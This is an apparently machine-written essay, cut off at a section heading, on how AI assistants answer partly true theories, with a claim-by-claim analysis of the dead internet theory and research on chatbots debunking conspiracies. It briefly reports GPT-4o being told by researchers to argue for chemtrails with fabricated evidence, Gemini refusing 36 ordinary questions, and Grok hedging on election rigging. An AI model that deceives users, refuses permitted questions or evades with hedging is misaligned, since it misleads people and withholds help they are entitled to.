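# How AI assistants should answer questions about partly true theories

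## What makes a theory partly true, and why such theories are hard to answer

A partly true theory combines at least one documented claim with at least one that is unsupported or unresolved. A claim is documented if public records, measurements or admissions establish it. One current example, the dead internet theory, holds that bots (automated programs) and machine-made content have displaced most human activity online. The version that an anonymous forum user posted in 2021 adds that the US government is behind the change and uses it to manipulate the population. Measurements support some of the first claim, but nobody has shown that the second is true. People now ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude about theories like this, and the assistants' developers have to decide what a good answer looks like.

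Suppose a user asks, "Is the dead internet theory real?" An assistant could reply: "No. It is a baseless conspiracy theory. The internet is full of real people." This is flat debunking, in which the assistant rejects the whole theory without acknowledging its documented claims. The assistant could also reply: "Yes. Bots have taken over the internet, and the people who warned about it were right all along." This is uncritical agreement, in which the assistant endorses the whole theory because some of it is documented or because the user seems to believe it.

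The flat debunking is wrong to call the theory "baseless". Osmonbekov (2026), in *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right*, reported for *Fortune* that bots generated 57.5% of webpage requests in June 2026, according to the network company Cloudflare. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, found signs of AI authorship on 10% of a random sample of English-language webpages, and on over a third of those published since ChatGPT came out. The internet is full of real people, but that doesn't refute the theory, which is about proportions. A user who has seen the Cloudflare figure will notice the error and then have some reason to discount what the assistant correctly said about the government plot.

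The uncritical agreement makes two mistakes. The first is to treat traffic as a measure of who writes the web. A crawler that fetches a thousand pages adds a thousand requests to the count but writes nothing, so bots can make most of the requests while people still write most of the pages. In the sample that Bestvater and colleagues drew, nine in ten pages showed no significant sign of AI authorship. The second mistake is to say the theory was "right all along", which also endorses its claim of a plot. Traffic counts have no bearing on that claim, because search engines, AI companies and shopping agents raise them for their own reasons. Osmonbekov's headline can lead readers to the same mistake. In the article, the theory means only that non-human activity dominates the internet, which is a fair reading of the traffic numbers, but a reader who met the theory in its 2021 form will take the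 headline to confirm much more.

Partly true theories are hard to answer partly because people ask for one verdict on several claims. The name "dead internet theory" is also ambiguous. In January 2026, Hal Berghel, a computer scientist at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, defended a core version of the theory without the conspiracy, so two people can argue over whether the theory is real while having different versions in mind.

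### Conspiracy theories, including the true ones

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conspiracy Theories* article defines a conspiracy theory as an explanation in which a conspiracy among a group of agents is a central ingredient. This neutral definition leaves open whether the explanation is true, and some have been. In *Of Conspiracy Theories* (1999), the philosopher Brian Keeley wrote that such theories "are not necessarily wrong" and pointed to Watergate, in which President Nixon's aides covered up their part in a burglary, and to the Iran-Contra affair, in which US officials secretly sold arms to Iran and passed the proceeds to Nicaraguan rebels. *What Is a Conspiracy Theory?* notes that the standard account of the September 11 attacks also fits the definition, because a small group of al-Qaeda members plotted them in secret.

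Most people, though, say "That's just a conspiracy theory" to mean that a claim is false, and some researchers build that judgement into their definition of the term. *Just Asking Questions* (FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues, 2025), which tested how chatbots respond to such theories, reserves the label for theories without authoritative evidence and classes Watergate as a conspiracy instead. *What Is a Conspiracy Theory?* also leans towards a critical definition, on which these theories are speculative, convoluted, amateurish and immune to counter-evidence. Its argument for this definition is partly political: anyone who treats an antisemitic forgery such as the *Protocols of the Elders of Zion* as one more hypothesis to weigh misses why it was forged.

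That is a serious point about some theories, but a loaded definition works badly for an assistant. The assistant would have to judge a theory before it could apply the label, and if the theory were partly true, the label would also cover its documented claims. The neutral definition is more useful here, but it needs a small change because, taken literally, it covers surprise parties. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) therefore requires that the secret be a matter of public interest.

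An assistant can be neutral about a theory and still judge it unlikely to be true. Costello and colleagues asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an automated fact-check rated 91% of the resulting claims false and 2% true. However, the check graded each theory as the participant had restated it, and a false theory can still contain some truth. Some partly true theories don't involve a conspiracy at all, such as "Machines now write most of the web", which claims more than the evidence supports.

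A speculative claim is a part of a theory that goes beyond the available evidence. It often concerns intent or coordination, which outsiders can rarely observe. It may turn out to be true, as the Watergate reporters' early suspicions did.

### Credence and calibration

Credence is the probability a person or model assigns to a claim, from 0 to 1. Researchers usually measure it by asking for a number; Costello and colleagues used a scale from 0 to 100. In a hypothetical example, someone might assign 0.95 to "bots make more than half of all page requests" and 0.02 to "the US government arranged this to control the public". Their credence that both claims are true cannot exceed 0.02, because both can be true only if the second is. They should therefore say that the first claim in the dead internet theory is almost certainly true but that the theory as a whole is almost certainly false. A yes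 or no answer would convey only one of these judgments.

Calibration is the match between confidence and truth. If someone is well calibrated, about 70% of the claims they hold with 70% confidence are true. If only 40% are true, they are overconfident. An example in which four people rate 20 claims, ten true and ten false, shows that calibration leaves something out.

| Credence given | How many of those claims are true | Calibrated? | Tells true from false? |
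|---|---|---|---|
| 90% to all 20 | 10 of 20 | No | No |
| 10% to all 20 | 10 of 20 | No | No |
| 50% to all 20 | 10 of 20 | Yes | No |
| 90% to ten, 10% to the other ten | 9 of 10, and 1 of 10 | Yes | Yes |

Someone who trusts an uncritical assistant moves towards the top row, and someone who trusts one that flatly debunks theories moves towards the second row. The person who answers 50% to everything is perfectly calibrated but hasn't learned which claims to believe. That person lacks discrimination, the tendency to give higher credence to true claims than to false ones. Statisticians use scoring rules to reward calibration and discrimination with a single number. An answer about a partly true theory should move people towards the bottom row.

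### Four ways in which fact and speculation mix

Partly true theories often give an invented cause for a real phenomenon. Aircraft do leave white trails of condensation across the sky, but the chemtrail theory attributes them to a secret government spraying programme. The dead internet theory similarly attributes a measured rise in bots to a plot. In such cases, an assistant can explain the ordinary cause as well as deny the invented one.

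A real abuse in the past can also make a claim about the present seem more believable. In 1953 the director of the CIA authorised MKUltra, a research programme on controlling human behaviour. Its 149 subprojects included drug experiments on prisoners and psychiatric patients, and many of the subjects did not know they were part of a CIA test. MKUltra and related programmes had largely ended by the mid-1970s, and the National Security Archive (2024), a research institute that collects declassified records, has published more than 1,200 documents on them. In February 2026 the *Daily Mail* said that CIA files revealed a blueprint for manipulating Americans' minds through vaccines, and Anna Paulina Luna, who chairs a congressional task force on declassification, responded by proposing a hearing on MKUltra.

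The memo behind that headline dates from April 1952. In it, a consultant to Artichoke, an earlier CIA interrogation project, suggested research on drugs that agents could hide in food, cola or cigarettes, or give under cover of a vaccination. Artichoke interrogators did use sham medical treatment to drug people. But as the National Security Archive (2026) pointed out on the eve of the hearing, nothing in the document suggests that the CIA ever tried to control minds with real vaccines, or used sham ones on whole populations. An assistant would be badly wrong to say either that the CIA never did anything like that or that it must be doing it now because it did it then.

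Theories about MKUltra are also hard to answer because the CIA's outgoing director, Richard Helms, ordered the main research files destroyed in 1973. An assistant therefore cannot tell a user that the surviving record is complete. It can only say that a missing file doesn't support any particular claim about what was in it, which is correct but not very satisfying to someone already suspicious.

The 1952 memo also illustrates a mistake that appears on its own in other theories, which is to treat a real capability as proof that someone used it. Pilots can seed clouds to produce some extra rain, and when Hurricane Milton struck Florida in October 2024, a rumour spread that Democrats had created the storm and were controlling it. Supporters of the dead internet theory make the same mistake when they argue that because a government could run huge numbers of bots, one is running the internet.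 They lack evidence of use, such as contracts, leaked orders or accounts that investigators have traced to an agency, and an assistant can say so without denying that the capability exists.

Finally, people treat an unresolved question as settled. "Why did the CIA kill JFK?", one of the questions that FitzGerald and colleagues put to chatbots, assumes an answer that no investigation has established. Frank Olson, an Army scientist, fell to his death from a New York hotel in 1953, ten days after CIA staff spiked his drink with LSD. The drugging is documented and the official ruling was suicide, but members of his family dispute that he jumped. The origin of COVID-19 is a more recent example of an unresolved question.

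Sceptics can make this mistake too. FitzGerald and colleagues list the Kennedy theories among five that are "well-known and comprehensively debunked", yet when the chatbots gave unusually non-committal answers about the assassination, the researchers attributed this to how many questions are still open. These descriptions conflict if they apply to the theory as a whole, though both can be fair if they apply to different claims within it.

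### Why the matter presses on assistants

Newspapers, teachers and friends have always had to answer questions like these. AI assistants differ from them first in how many people they can reach. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that 49% of US adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from 33% in 2024, when the question was worded slightly differently. It also reports that 24% used them daily, 42% used them to search for information and 13% used them to get news. It may matter as much that 60% read the AI summaries at the top of search results, since many people therefore get a model's answer without opening a chatbot. The trade publication Hello Partner (2026) reported in June that ChatGPT's app had reached 1 billion monthly users worldwide. None of these figures counts questions about partly true theories, which are presumably a small share of the total. If one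 in a thousand of the ChatGPT app's users asked such a question in a given month, that would be a million people.

People who ask the same AI model about the dead internet theory will tend to hear the same mistake, whereas people who ask their friends will hear many different ones, some too credulous and some too dismissive. FitzGerald and colleagues saw an extreme form of this in November 2024, when Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash responded to 36 of their questions with one of three nearly identical refusals. The models they tested are long out of date, but a model still tends to give everyone much the same answer, so a developer who improves that answer improves it for everyone who asks.

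A conversation can also last as long as the user keeps typing, and a person's belief can change a lot in one sitting. One participant in the experiments of Costello and colleagues was initially 49% confident that the government spreads chemtrails to control behaviour. The researchers had instructed the model, GPT-4o, to argue for the theory, and it did so with fabricated evidence. The participant's confidence rose to 99%, then fell to 10% after a second conversation in which the model rebutted the false claims. This swing was unusually large (the average rise in that study was about 12 points), and ordinary assistants are not instructed to mislead.

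Partly true theories suit long conversations because a user can start with the documented claims. The user might ask whether bots make most page requests, then whether governments have ever run fake accounts, and the right answer to both is yes. If the user then asks whether a government is behind the whole thing, a "no" may look timid. FitzGerald and colleagues asked only single questions, and they acknowledge that persistent users might get different answers over several rounds.

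They also warn that bluntly shutting a user down may do nearly as much damage as endorsing the theory. They base this warning on research suggesting that corrections can entrench a belief, a finding they describe elsewhere in the paper as disputed. So there is no agreed default, and there are three competing views. The first is that the assistant should tell the user firmly and plainly that the theory is wrong and why. The second is that it should lay out the evidence and the competing interpretations, and leave the verdict to the user. The third is that it should split the theory into separate claims and judge each on its own evidence.

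## The dead internet theory, claim by claim

All three views assume that the assistant knows which parts of a theory are documented. Working this out for the dead internet theory takes some effort, because its best-known statistics come from companies that sell protection against bots, and news reports often cite them as evidence for the wrong claim.

### Where the theory came from

The theory grew out of posts on anonymous imageboards. In 2021 a user called IlluminatiPirate gathered the idea into one thread on a forum named Agora Road's Macintosh Cafe. *Dead internet theory*, a personal web page, quotes the thread's opening complaint that the internet "feels empty and devoid of people", unlike the internet of 2007. According to Thred's *What is the dead internet theory and is it real*, IlluminatiPirate called the bot invasion the "setup" and the alleged government plot, a "gaslighting of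 the entire world population", the "thesis".

The theory reached a wide audience that September through *The Atlantic*. Tiffany (2021), in *The ‘Dead-Internet Theory’ Is Wrong but Feels True*, opened with Twitter accounts that all posted variants of "i hate texting" and collected up to 48,000 likes each. The article also ran under a headline saying that the internet had "died" five years earlier, in 2016, which gives sceptics a date to check. Within two weeks, Boing Boing's *The weird new conspiracy theory that the Internet has been dead* (2021) offered a rival explanation, that much of the manipulation is real but companies do it openly to sell things.

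Since then, both narrower and broader versions of the theory have appeared. Berghel's "leaner" version keeps only the machine-made content, the difficulty of telling it from human work and the mistrust that results. Some believers go further than the original and hold that society has already collapsed and that something, perhaps aliens, keeps the internet running to hide the fact. The Conversation's *The dead internet theory makes eerie claims about an AI-run web* says the theory isn't "really claiming" that most of its readers' personal interactions online are fake, but the Agora Road thread gives the opposite impression.

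### Bots make most web requests

On June 3, 2026, Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, announced on X that bots had passed human traffic online "for the first time in the Internet's history". More than 20% of the web sits behind Cloudflare's network, so the company can observe a lot of traffic. Prince based the claim on Cloudflare's figure of 57.5% for bots' share of traffic. Tom's Hardware's *‘Bots have now passed human traffic online,’ Cloudflare boss laments* (2026) noted that he called the data "a bit messy" in a reply.

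The figure is narrower than the announcement because it covers only HTTP requests "for HTML pages", according to the label in Cloudflare's *Worldwide Overview*. An HTTP request is a message that a browser or other program sends to a server to get a file, and an HTML file holds a page's text and structure. The chart leaves out images, scripts, video and most of the data that phone apps fetch, because they come in other formats. Cloudflare (2026) added the option to filter this chart by content type on May 20, two weeks before Prince's post. Without the filter, humans make more requests than bots. TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026), which draws on Cloudflare's data, gives bots 35.2% of all requests in the week to June 22 and 35.5% in the third quarter.

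The flyingpenguin blog post *Cloudflare CEO is Lying to You About the Bot Traffic Jump* accuses Prince of picking the HTML number and passing it off as a fact about the whole internet. It suggests this was a sales pitch, since Cloudflare sells a service that charges AI companies for crawling. The complaint about the wording is right, because Prince wrote "online" and the number covers only web pages.

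Counting HTML requests is still sensible. When a person opens a page, the browser fetches the HTML file and then the images, fonts and scripts, whereas a crawler collecting only text can stop after the first file. A count of all files therefore counts one human visit many times. The two Cloudflare figures are consistent if people's browsers make about two and a half times as many requests per HTML page as bots do. The HTML share is the better guide to who is opening web pages, and the share of all requests is somewhat closer to who is using the internet. Neither measures attention, and as Tom's Hardware points out, people still account for most of the time spent in apps, on streaming services and in endless feeds, none of which produce page requests at the rate a bot does.

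The "first time in history" part is wrong, as Cloudflare's own data show. In its review of 2025, Cloudflare reported that bots other than AI bots made half of all HTML requests at the start of that year, seven percentage points more than people. People therefore made 43% of requests and bots of all kinds made 57%, almost exactly the split that Prince announced seventeen months later. By December 2, 2025, people's share had risen to 47%, but bots still made the other 53%. The comparison is rough because Cloudflare may have changed how it classifies bots in between, but it is unlikely that bots first overtook people in June 2026.

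Older estimates point the same way. Imperva, a security company now owned by the French group Thales, has estimated bot traffic on its customers' sites since 2012, at first under the name Incapsula. Smithsonian magazine's *The Majority of Web Traffic Comes From Robots* covered an early edition of the company's report, in which humans made about 40% of visits. Imperva's *Human’s Take Back the Web* (2015) reported a human majority "for the first time", but its *Bot Traffic Report 2016* showed a bot majority again a year later. The most recent edition, *Bad Bot Report 2026* (2026), puts bots at 53% of traffic in 2025.

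| Year of the data | Bots' share on Imperva's network |
|---|---|
| 2012 | About 51% |
| 2013 | About 60% |
| 2015 | 48.5% |
| 2016 | 51.8% |
| 2023 | 49.6% |
| 2024 | 51% |
| 2025 | 53% |

The company's press releases don't always agree with its data series. Thales' *Bots now make up nearly half of all internet traffic globally* (2024) called 2023's 49.6% the highest share since monitoring began in 2013, although the 2013 and 2016 figures are both higher. Thales' *Artificial Intelligence Fuels Rise of Hard-to-Detect Bots* (2025) said that bots had overtaken humans in 2024 for the first time in a decade, although the series also shows bots ahead in 2016. Osmonbekov reports that Thales dates the crossover to 2023, when its published figure was below half. An assistant that searches the web for this topic will find these claims and should not repeat them.

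Imperva's yearly figures are also not fully comparable. Its 2015 sample came from sites with at least ten human visitors a day, while the 2016 sample included sites with fewer. Bots visit even obscure sites, and they made 93.3% of visits to those least-visited ones. Some of the rise between the two years may therefore come from the change of sample. Figures also differ between networks. TechSpot's *Bots have officially overtaken humans on the internet* (2026) cites 42% for 2024 from Akamai, a Cloudflare competitor.

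Bot detection also introduces errors. Osmonbekov notes that AI agents that browse like people often slip past the filters, so the counts may be too low. But TechnologyChecker noticed that Cloudflare's bot share jumped by about two percentage points in the United States, Germany and Singapore on the same day, September 24, 2026. That looks more like a new classification rule than a sudden change in bot behavior.

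News coverage also got the type of bot wrong. SiliconANGLE's *AI agent web traffic has surpassed that of humans* (2026) treats the whole 57% as AI agents, programs that browse on a user's behalf, but most of it comes from other bots. Among bots whose operators identify themselves, search engine crawlers made 40% of requests in 2025 and AI crawlers 20%, according to Cloudflare. Page visits in response to a chatbot user's question grew more than 21-fold that year, but still made up under 4% of AI crawling in the third quarter of 2026. Far more AI crawling collects training data, which accounted for 52% of requests from crawlers whose purpose Cloudflare could identify, according to the company's post *Content Independence Day, one year on* (Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear). Thales (2026) attributes 40% of all traffic on its network to hostile bots, which try passwords or hoard tickets, and 13%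 to harmless automation.

Even AI agents don't simply replace people on the web. In IBM's *The web's top user?* (2026), the engineer Sandi Besen notes that a research agent may run about 20 searches to answer one question. Those searches count as bot traffic even though a person wanted the answer.

An assistant can therefore say with confidence that bots make most requests for web pages, and that they probably did in several earlier years. It should not say that they generate most internet traffic.

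### AI writes most of the text

The best evidence on authorship is still the study by Bestvater and colleagues. They ran about 490,000 English-language pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, through a detection model called Open Pangram. The 10% they found for July 2026 is an average across domains with very different rates. In samples from early 2026, the detector flagged 9.4% of pages on .com domains, 4.6% on .org, and about 1% on .edu and .gov.

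SiliconANGLE repeats a much higher estimate from an Axios report, that AI creates 52% of the articles posted online. The estimate comes from the search-marketing firm Graphite, which sampled articles published up to May 2025 and found that AI was writing about half of the new ones.

These results can all be correct because they have different denominators. The 10% is a share of everything in the sample, including pages from years when no chatbot existed. The same study's figure of over a third covers only pages published since ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Graphite's half is a share of only the newest articles, which leaves out pages such as shop listings and forum threads. The first two figures imply that fewer than 30% of the sampled pages date from after ChatGPT's release, since the flagged pages are a tenth of the total and more than a third of the newer ones. The overall share will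 also keep rising for years even if AI's share of new writing stays the same, because newer pages will make up a growing part of the total.

Bestvater and colleagues acknowledge that the detector misjudges individual documents, but their early samples allow a rough check on whether false alarms are producing the trend. In 2021 and the first half of 2022, before ChatGPT, the detector flagged about 1% of .com pages, and people must have written nearly all of those. False alarms might therefore explain one of the ten percentage points, but not the growth, unless people have started to write like chatbots. It is harder to check how much AI text the detector misses, because text that someone has edited thoroughly may pass as human.

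The sample also has gaps, because Common Crawl's crawler is among those that site owners most often ban outright, according to Cloudflare. If newspapers and other sites that pay writers are more likely to ban it, the archive will overstate how much of the web is machine-written.

A flagged page may also have a person behind it. Bestvater and colleagues count pages that AI wrote "or substantially edited", which would include a small business owner's draft that a chatbot had rewritten. Prince made a related point when he told NBC News, according to SiliconANGLE, that the dead internet theory is wrong because AI lets many more people publish. That is an optimistic view of a flood of AI text, and Prince has an interest in the matter, but it does separate two questions that the theory treats as one: whether a machine produced the words and whether a human wanted to say something.

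Finally, AI's share of published articles can overstate its share of what people read. One operator can publish ten thousand articles overnight that nobody opens. Graphite found that AI had written only about 14% of the articles it examined from Google's search results. Bots may be the main audience for many of the AI-written articles that don't appear there, as they were for the obscure sites in Imperva's 2016 sample.

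### Many social media accounts are bots

Here the evidence is much weaker, because outsiders can't see the data they would need and platforms benefit from reporting low numbers. Meta has for years estimated that fake accounts make up 3% to 5% of Facebook's monthly users. Lynnette Ng and Kathleen Carley, of Carnegie Mellon University, reported in 2025 that about 20% of the accounts discussing major world events on Twitter, now X, were bots. These figures don't necessarily conflict, because elections and wars attract more bots than everyday topics do, and the bots Ng and Carley counted can include honest automated news feeds. Their software also infers automation from how an account behaves, so it will mislabel some people who post very often.

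SiliconANGLE claims that bots generate around 40% of all Facebook posts. The number appears to come from an analysis by the detection company Originality.ai, which estimated the share of long posts written by AI, not the share of all posts made by bots.

Personal impressions are a poor substitute for a count. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in September 2025 that there seemed to be "really a lot of LLM-run twitter accounts now" (an LLM, or large language model, is the kind of system behind ChatGPT). He may well be right, but he gave no count. Bots are also hard to count by eye. The accounts Tiffany described posted the same joke about texting with small variations, which could have come from a network of bots or from teenagers who had noticed how many likes the joke got.

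A recent case is Digg, a link-sharing site that its founder Kevin Rose and Reddit co-founder Alexis Ohanian relaunched in open beta on January 14, 2026. They closed it on March 14, blaming an "unprecedented bot problem" among other difficulties. In May it returned as an aggregator of AI news, without the open community. Ohanian had told Rose in October 2025 that the dead internet theory was real, so they must have expected some trouble with bots.

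Digg's failed relaunch is good evidence that bots can make a new site unworkable. Users voted on which links rose to the top, so fake votes were worth money, and the site didn't yet have enough real users to outvote the bots. Both conditions are weaker on Facebook, so Digg's failure doesn't show what share of Facebook accounts are fake. The claim that bots caused the failure also comes from Digg's own owners.

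### Platforms profit from synthetic accounts, or add their own

Meta has confirmed the claim that platforms add synthetic accounts. Connor Hayes, then its vice-president of product for generative AI, said at the end of 2024 that the company expected AI characters to exist on its platforms "kind of in the same way that accounts do", with biographies, profile pictures and posts. When the remark spread in January 2025, users found AI profiles left over from a 2023 test, and Meta deleted them within days. Facebook also offers an AI that answers a question in a group if no member has replied within an hour.

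Meta did this openly. It labelled the profiles as AI, and Hayes described the product plan to the press. This is one of the more useful facts about the theory for an assistant, because it shows a large company deliberately putting artificial participants among real ones and publicly stating its reasons.

It is less clear whether platforms profit from other people's bots. More posts and clicks create more space for advertisements, and The Conversation suggests that the social media giants could remove a great deal of bot activity "if they so chose". But bots don't buy anything, and advertisers who discover they have paid to reach bots want refunds. Engineers at YouTube once worried that fake views would become so common that their detection system would start treating real views as fake, which they called "the Inversion". Their concern suggests that YouTube had something to lose from fake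 views. The incentive is plausible, but nobody has published a reliable figure for how much platforms earn from bots.

### Governments run influence operations

The theory is right that governments use fake accounts to influence public opinion, and the US government is one of them. In July 2024 the US Justice Department said it had seized two web domains and searched 968 accounts on X belonging to a Russian bot farm. An employee of the state broadcaster RT had led the development of its software, which used AI to invent people, many supposedly American, who praised Russian policy. A month earlier, Reuters had revealed that the US military ran a covert campaign in 2020 and 2021 to discredit China's COVID-19 vaccine in the Philippines. Reuters identified at least 300 fake accounts, and a senior defence official confirmed the campaign.

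An assistant that tells a suspicious user "the US government doesn't do that sort of thing" is therefore factually wrong about the point the user cares about most. But X has hundreds of millions of users, so 968 accounts amount to only a few in every million. Investigators surely haven't found every operation, but the ones they have found tried to influence particular debates in particular countries, not to replace the other users.

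This difference is easy to blur by accident. An article in The Conversation discusses influence campaigns around the war in Ukraine, then cites the statistic that bots made nearly half of all internet traffic in 2022, as though that figure showed the size of the campaigns.

### One coordinated plot replaced human activity

This is the thesis of the Agora Road thread. A programme that displaced most human activity online would have to run for a decade or more, across rival companies and in many countries. It would need budgets, contractors and a very large staff, some of whom would probably have talked. If the thesis were true, security researchers would keep tracing fake accounts to the same operator, and measurements of bots and machine-written text would show an abrupt change around the time the takeover supposedly happened.

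Nobody has produced contracts or witnesses, or identified a common operator behind the bots. The bots that researchers can identify belong to companies such as Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta, which compete with each other and have obvious commercial uses for the data they collect. Many hostile bots remain unidentified, but stealing passwords and reselling tickets are sufficient motives for running them.

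The measurements also count against the thesis, whose 2016 date makes it easier to test. On Imperva's network, the bots' share was lower in 2016 than in 2013. In 2021, when IlluminatiPirate was writing, the detector that Bestvater and colleagues used flagged only about 1% of .com pages. A believer could answer that the government had a secret text generator whose style the detector doesn't recognise. That is possible, but it adds a new unsupported claim to rescue the old one. It is more natural to conclude that the thread was wrong about the internet of its time, and that some of what it described began to happen after ChatGPT, for other reasons. Headlines announcing that the theory "was right" treat that mistaken description as a prediction.

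A lack of evidence is a weaker reason to doubt something secret, and how much weaker depends on how hard the secret would be to keep. The Pentagon's campaign involved a few hundred accounts, and the military wanted it kept quiet, but reporters still found it within four years. An operation that ran most of the internet would be much harder to hide. An assistant therefore has good reason to say that the plot is very unlikely, rather than just unproven, while granting that smaller secret operations almost certainly exist.

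| Claim | Best evidence | What it does not show | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bots make most web requests | 57.5% of requests for HTML pages on Cloudflare's network in June 2026; 53% of traffic on Imperva's in 2025 | That bots make most internet traffic (about 35% of all requests on Cloudflare's network), or that this is new | Documented for web pages |
| AI writes most of the text | 10% of sampled English-language pages in July 2026, over a third of those published since ChatGPT, and about half of new articles in Graphite's sample | What share of the text people read is AI-written, or whether a person was behind it | Unsupported for the web as a whole; unresolved for new articles |
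| Many social media accounts are bots | About 20% of accounts in discussions of world events on Twitter; Digg's closure in March 2026 | The share on any whole platform | Documented that there are many; the share is unresolved |
| Platforms add synthetic accounts or profit from them | Meta's stated plans and its own AI profiles | That platforms hide such accounts, or how much bots earn them | Adding them is documented; the profit is unresolved |
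| Governments run influence operations | The Russian bot farm of 2024; the Pentagon's vaccine campaign of 2020–21 | That such operations make up more than a tiny part of online activity | Documented |
| One coordinated plot replaced human activity | None | Not applicable | Unsupported and very unlikely |

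## The case for firm correction

On this view, an assistant should tell the user plainly that an unsupported theory is wrong and give specific evidence against it. The assistant can still acknowledge the parts that are true. For example, a firm answer about the dead internet theory could grant that bots make most requests for web pages, but say directly that a government plot is very unlikely.

One reason for firmness is that unsupported theories do harm. Uko (2026), in *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, writes that in 2020 the theory that 5G cell towers were spreading the coronavirus led to scores of arson attacks on telecommunications equipment in Europe and North America. A comparable harm from the dead internet theory is harder to name, and the most likely harm is that believers dismiss real people as bots. But FitzGerald and colleagues argue that even theories that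 look harmless matter, because people who believe one conspiracy theory are more likely to believe others. Some of that link may come from a general suspicion of authority that makes many theories attractive at once. If so, correcting one theory would do less good than they suggest.

Hedging can also make a theory seem more likely than the evidence suggests. Suppose the evidence puts the chance of a government plot at 2%. An assistant that replies "some people believe this, and we may never know the full truth" has said nothing false, but the user could easily think the chance is close to even. FitzGerald and colleagues recorded an extreme case from the "Fun Mode" of Grok-2 Mini, a chatbot on X. When they asked whether Donald Trump had rigged the 2024 election, it replied, "There's evidence of smoke, but where there's smoke, there could be fire", and added that the smoke might also be burnt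 toast.

Both arguments would be weak if people ignored evidence against theories they believe. Many psychologists used to expect people to do so, because they thought conspiracy theories met needs such as feeling in control or special.

### An experiment with 2,190 believers

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand suspected that earlier corrections had failed because they were too generic. Believers often know a lot about their theory and can hold it for different reasons, so a standard rebuttal may miss what persuaded a particular person. A language model can respond to each person's own reasons.

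Each participant described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and the evidence that had led them to it. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model now long out of date, condensed the theory into one sentence, and the participant rated that sentence from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers excluded anyone who rated it below 50. They randomly assigned 60% of the remaining participants to discuss the theory with the model and the rest to discuss something neutral with it, such as whether dogs are better than cats. For the first group, the researchers gave the model each person's reasons and rating and instructed it to "very effectively persuade" them to drop the belief. Participants knew they were talking to an AI. After three rounds, which took 8.4 minutes on average, everyone rated the sentence again.

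In the first study, belief fell by 16.8 points more among people who discussed their theory than in the control group. In the second, the difference was 12.3 points. People who discussed their theory lowered their belief by about 20% of its starting level, for example from 80 to 64, so most of them still leaned towards believing it. In the first study, 27% of them ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group.

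The change also lasted, with no significant return toward the original beliefs when the researchers contacted the first study's participants again after ten days and after two months. About a third had dropped out by two months, but in the treatment group, those who left had started with beliefs similar to those of the people who stayed. The conversations even reduced belief among people who called their theory extremely important to their worldview, though only by about 6 points.

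Participants in the first study also rated 15 popular conspiracy theories before and after the conversation. Average belief in the theories that a person had believed at the start but had not discussed fell by 9.4 points in the treatment group and 3.3 points in the control group. Some fall is normal when researchers select high ratings and measure them again, because a few were high by chance. A gap of about 5 points between the groups remained after two months. This spillover is welcome for false theories. But the model had argued about a different theory, so at least some of the change must have come from a more general scepticism, which could also lower belief in true claims.

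The experiment provides little evidence about what happens when the theory is true. About 26 participants (1.2%) named a conspiracy that unquestionably happened, such as MKUltra. The treatment did not significantly lower their belief. Belief rose by an estimated 6.5 points relative to the control group, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 39 points to a rise of 52, too wide to show whether the treatment raised or lowered belief. The effect differed significantly from the effect on other theories, which is mildly reassuring. Costello, Pennycook and Rand also asked participants in the first study to rate three true conspiracies before and after the conversation, but the main article doesn't report how those ratings changed.

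MKUltra is an easy case because a model arguing against it will soon find declassified documents that confirm it. A partly true theory is more dangerous because the model can make many accurate points against the speculative claim, and the user may take them as evidence against the documented claim too. A professional fact-checker rated 127 of 128 claims from sample conversations as true and one as misleading, but did not assess what participants concluded from them.

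In June 2026 *Science* issued a formal warning about the paper, which it had published. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* says the researchers had found that the screening rules in the article didn't match those in their published analysis, and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. They reported that a corrected analysis, which the journal was still evaluating, gave results of the same direction, significance and substantive size. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* adds that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students have reproduced the result in two experiments of their own. Some of the figures may change, but the effect is unlikely to disappear.

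### Evidence seems to matter more than firmness

*Just the facts* reports a follow-up in which 1,297 people took part in one of eight versions of the conversation. Belief fell whether or not the researchers told participants that the AI aimed to change their minds. It also fell when they asked participants to debate the AI, when the model kept its answers concise, and when the model offered factual information without otherwise trying to persuade. The effect vanished only in the version where the model tried to persuade people without presenting any counterevidence.

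This result supports half of the case for firm correction, since specific evidence changes minds but the model didn't have to press for a conclusion. Each version had roughly 160 people, so small differences between the successful versions would be hard to detect. Firmness may therefore still add something, though it cannot replace reasons.

Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, tested bare denial more directly. They recruited 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 US election. Conversations tailored to each person's claim reduced confidence in it more than a simple statement that the claim was incorrect. An assistant that replies only "No, that's a baseless conspiracy theory" is therefore likely to be less persuasive than one that responds to the specifics of the person's claim, even when the theory is entirely false.

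It seems to matter little whether people think they are talking to an AI or a human expert. In the experiment reported in *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, researchers told some of the 955 participants that the model was an AI tool and others that it was a human expert. Participants' confidence in their beliefs fell in both groups, with no significant difference between them. It also fell for unwarranted beliefs that don't involve a conspiracy, so the method might work on an exaggeration such as "Machines now write most of the web".

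Researchers disagree about how well ordinary corrections work. In a review of studies on science misinformation, Chan and Albarracin estimate that a correction lowers belief by 0.39 standard deviations compared with leaving the misinformation alone. But people who have seen both the misinformation and the correction still believe the misinformation 0.34 standard deviations more than people who never saw it. Combining these comparisons gives a small effect that is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Critics responded that corrections do work, and Chan and Albarracin (2025) published a reply in *Nature Human Behaviour*. The comparison with uncorrected misinformation is more useful for an assistant, because a user who asks about a theory has already encountered it.

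### When the facts are not in yet

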